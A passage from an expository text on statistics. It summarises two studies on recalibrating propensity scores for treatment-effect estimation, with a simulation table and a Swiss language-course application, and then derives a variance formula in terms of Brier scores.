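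In *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni (2022) distorted the true propensity scores of 10,000 simulated people by different amounts, then recalibrated them by fitting a logistic curve. Removing a unit of calibration error reduced the error in the estimated effect about four to eight times as much when the probabilities were too extreme as when they were too moderate. They also tested five kinds of model on partly simulated data about 4,802 people. Recalibration helped tree-based models most, even though they had already tuned these models on the Brier score, and had little effect on logistic regression.

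*Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Ballinari and Bearth, 2024) separates the effects on bias and variance. It applies an augmented estimator, which also predicts the outcome, to 1,000 simulated samples of 2,000 people with a true effect of 0.5. The table gives the results for boosted trees and a complicated outcome. Venn-Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each person, once as if they were treated and once as if they were not, and combines the results.

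| Propensity scores | Recalibration | Bias | Standard deviation | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | None | −0.009 | 0.049 | 94% |
| Easy to predict | Venn-Abers | −0.006 | 0.049 | 95% |
| Hard to predict, extreme | None | 0.191 | 0.056 | 8% |
| Hard to predict, extreme | Venn-Abers | 0.022 | 0.063 | 93% |
| Hard to predict, extreme | Isotonic regression | −0.063 | 0.381 | 93% |

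The improvement came entirely from lower bias, while the standard deviation rose slightly. Isotonic regression did badly because it can give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which make the weights extremely large. It works well when the analyst only averages the predictions.

Ballinari and Bearth recommend choosing the recalibration method with the lowest Brier score. They tried this on data about 80,706 unemployed people in Switzerland, 2,412 of whom took a language course. Using the full data, they estimated that the course reduced employment in the first six months by 0.59 months, probably because participants had less time to look for work. In one random eighth of the data, the estimated reduction was 0.73 months without recalibration and 0.61 with the best-scoring method. In a random quarter, it was about 0.67 months with or without recalibration.

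On the full Swiss data, the best-known calibration method, Platt scaling (the logistic curve that Gutman and colleagues used), lowered the Brier score from 0.02871 to 0.02800 but raised the standard error from 0.021 to 0.030. The original probabilities were probably too close to the average, so correcting them made the weights less equal.

### Predicting the outcome or the treatment

The variance formula for estimated propensity scores contains both kinds of prediction. The mean of η(1 − η) is the Brier score of a perfect prediction of the outcome from the given features. If everyone has the same probability of treatment e, and q is the share who would find work, the formula becomes

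variance per person = q(1 − q) + (1/e − 1) × Brier score of η

For recent work, this gives 0.25 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.34, as in the table. The same formula gives the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best possible predictions, when e is the share of letters the clerk reads. A lower Brier score for the outcome always reduces this variance.

The propensity score instead appears in the denominator. A feature that predicts treatment but not the outcome leaves η(1 − η) unchanged and makes e vary, which raises the mean of 1/e. A feature that predicts both lowers η(1 − η) but also makes the weights less equal, so the variance can rise or fall. The analyst still needs such a feature to avoid bias.
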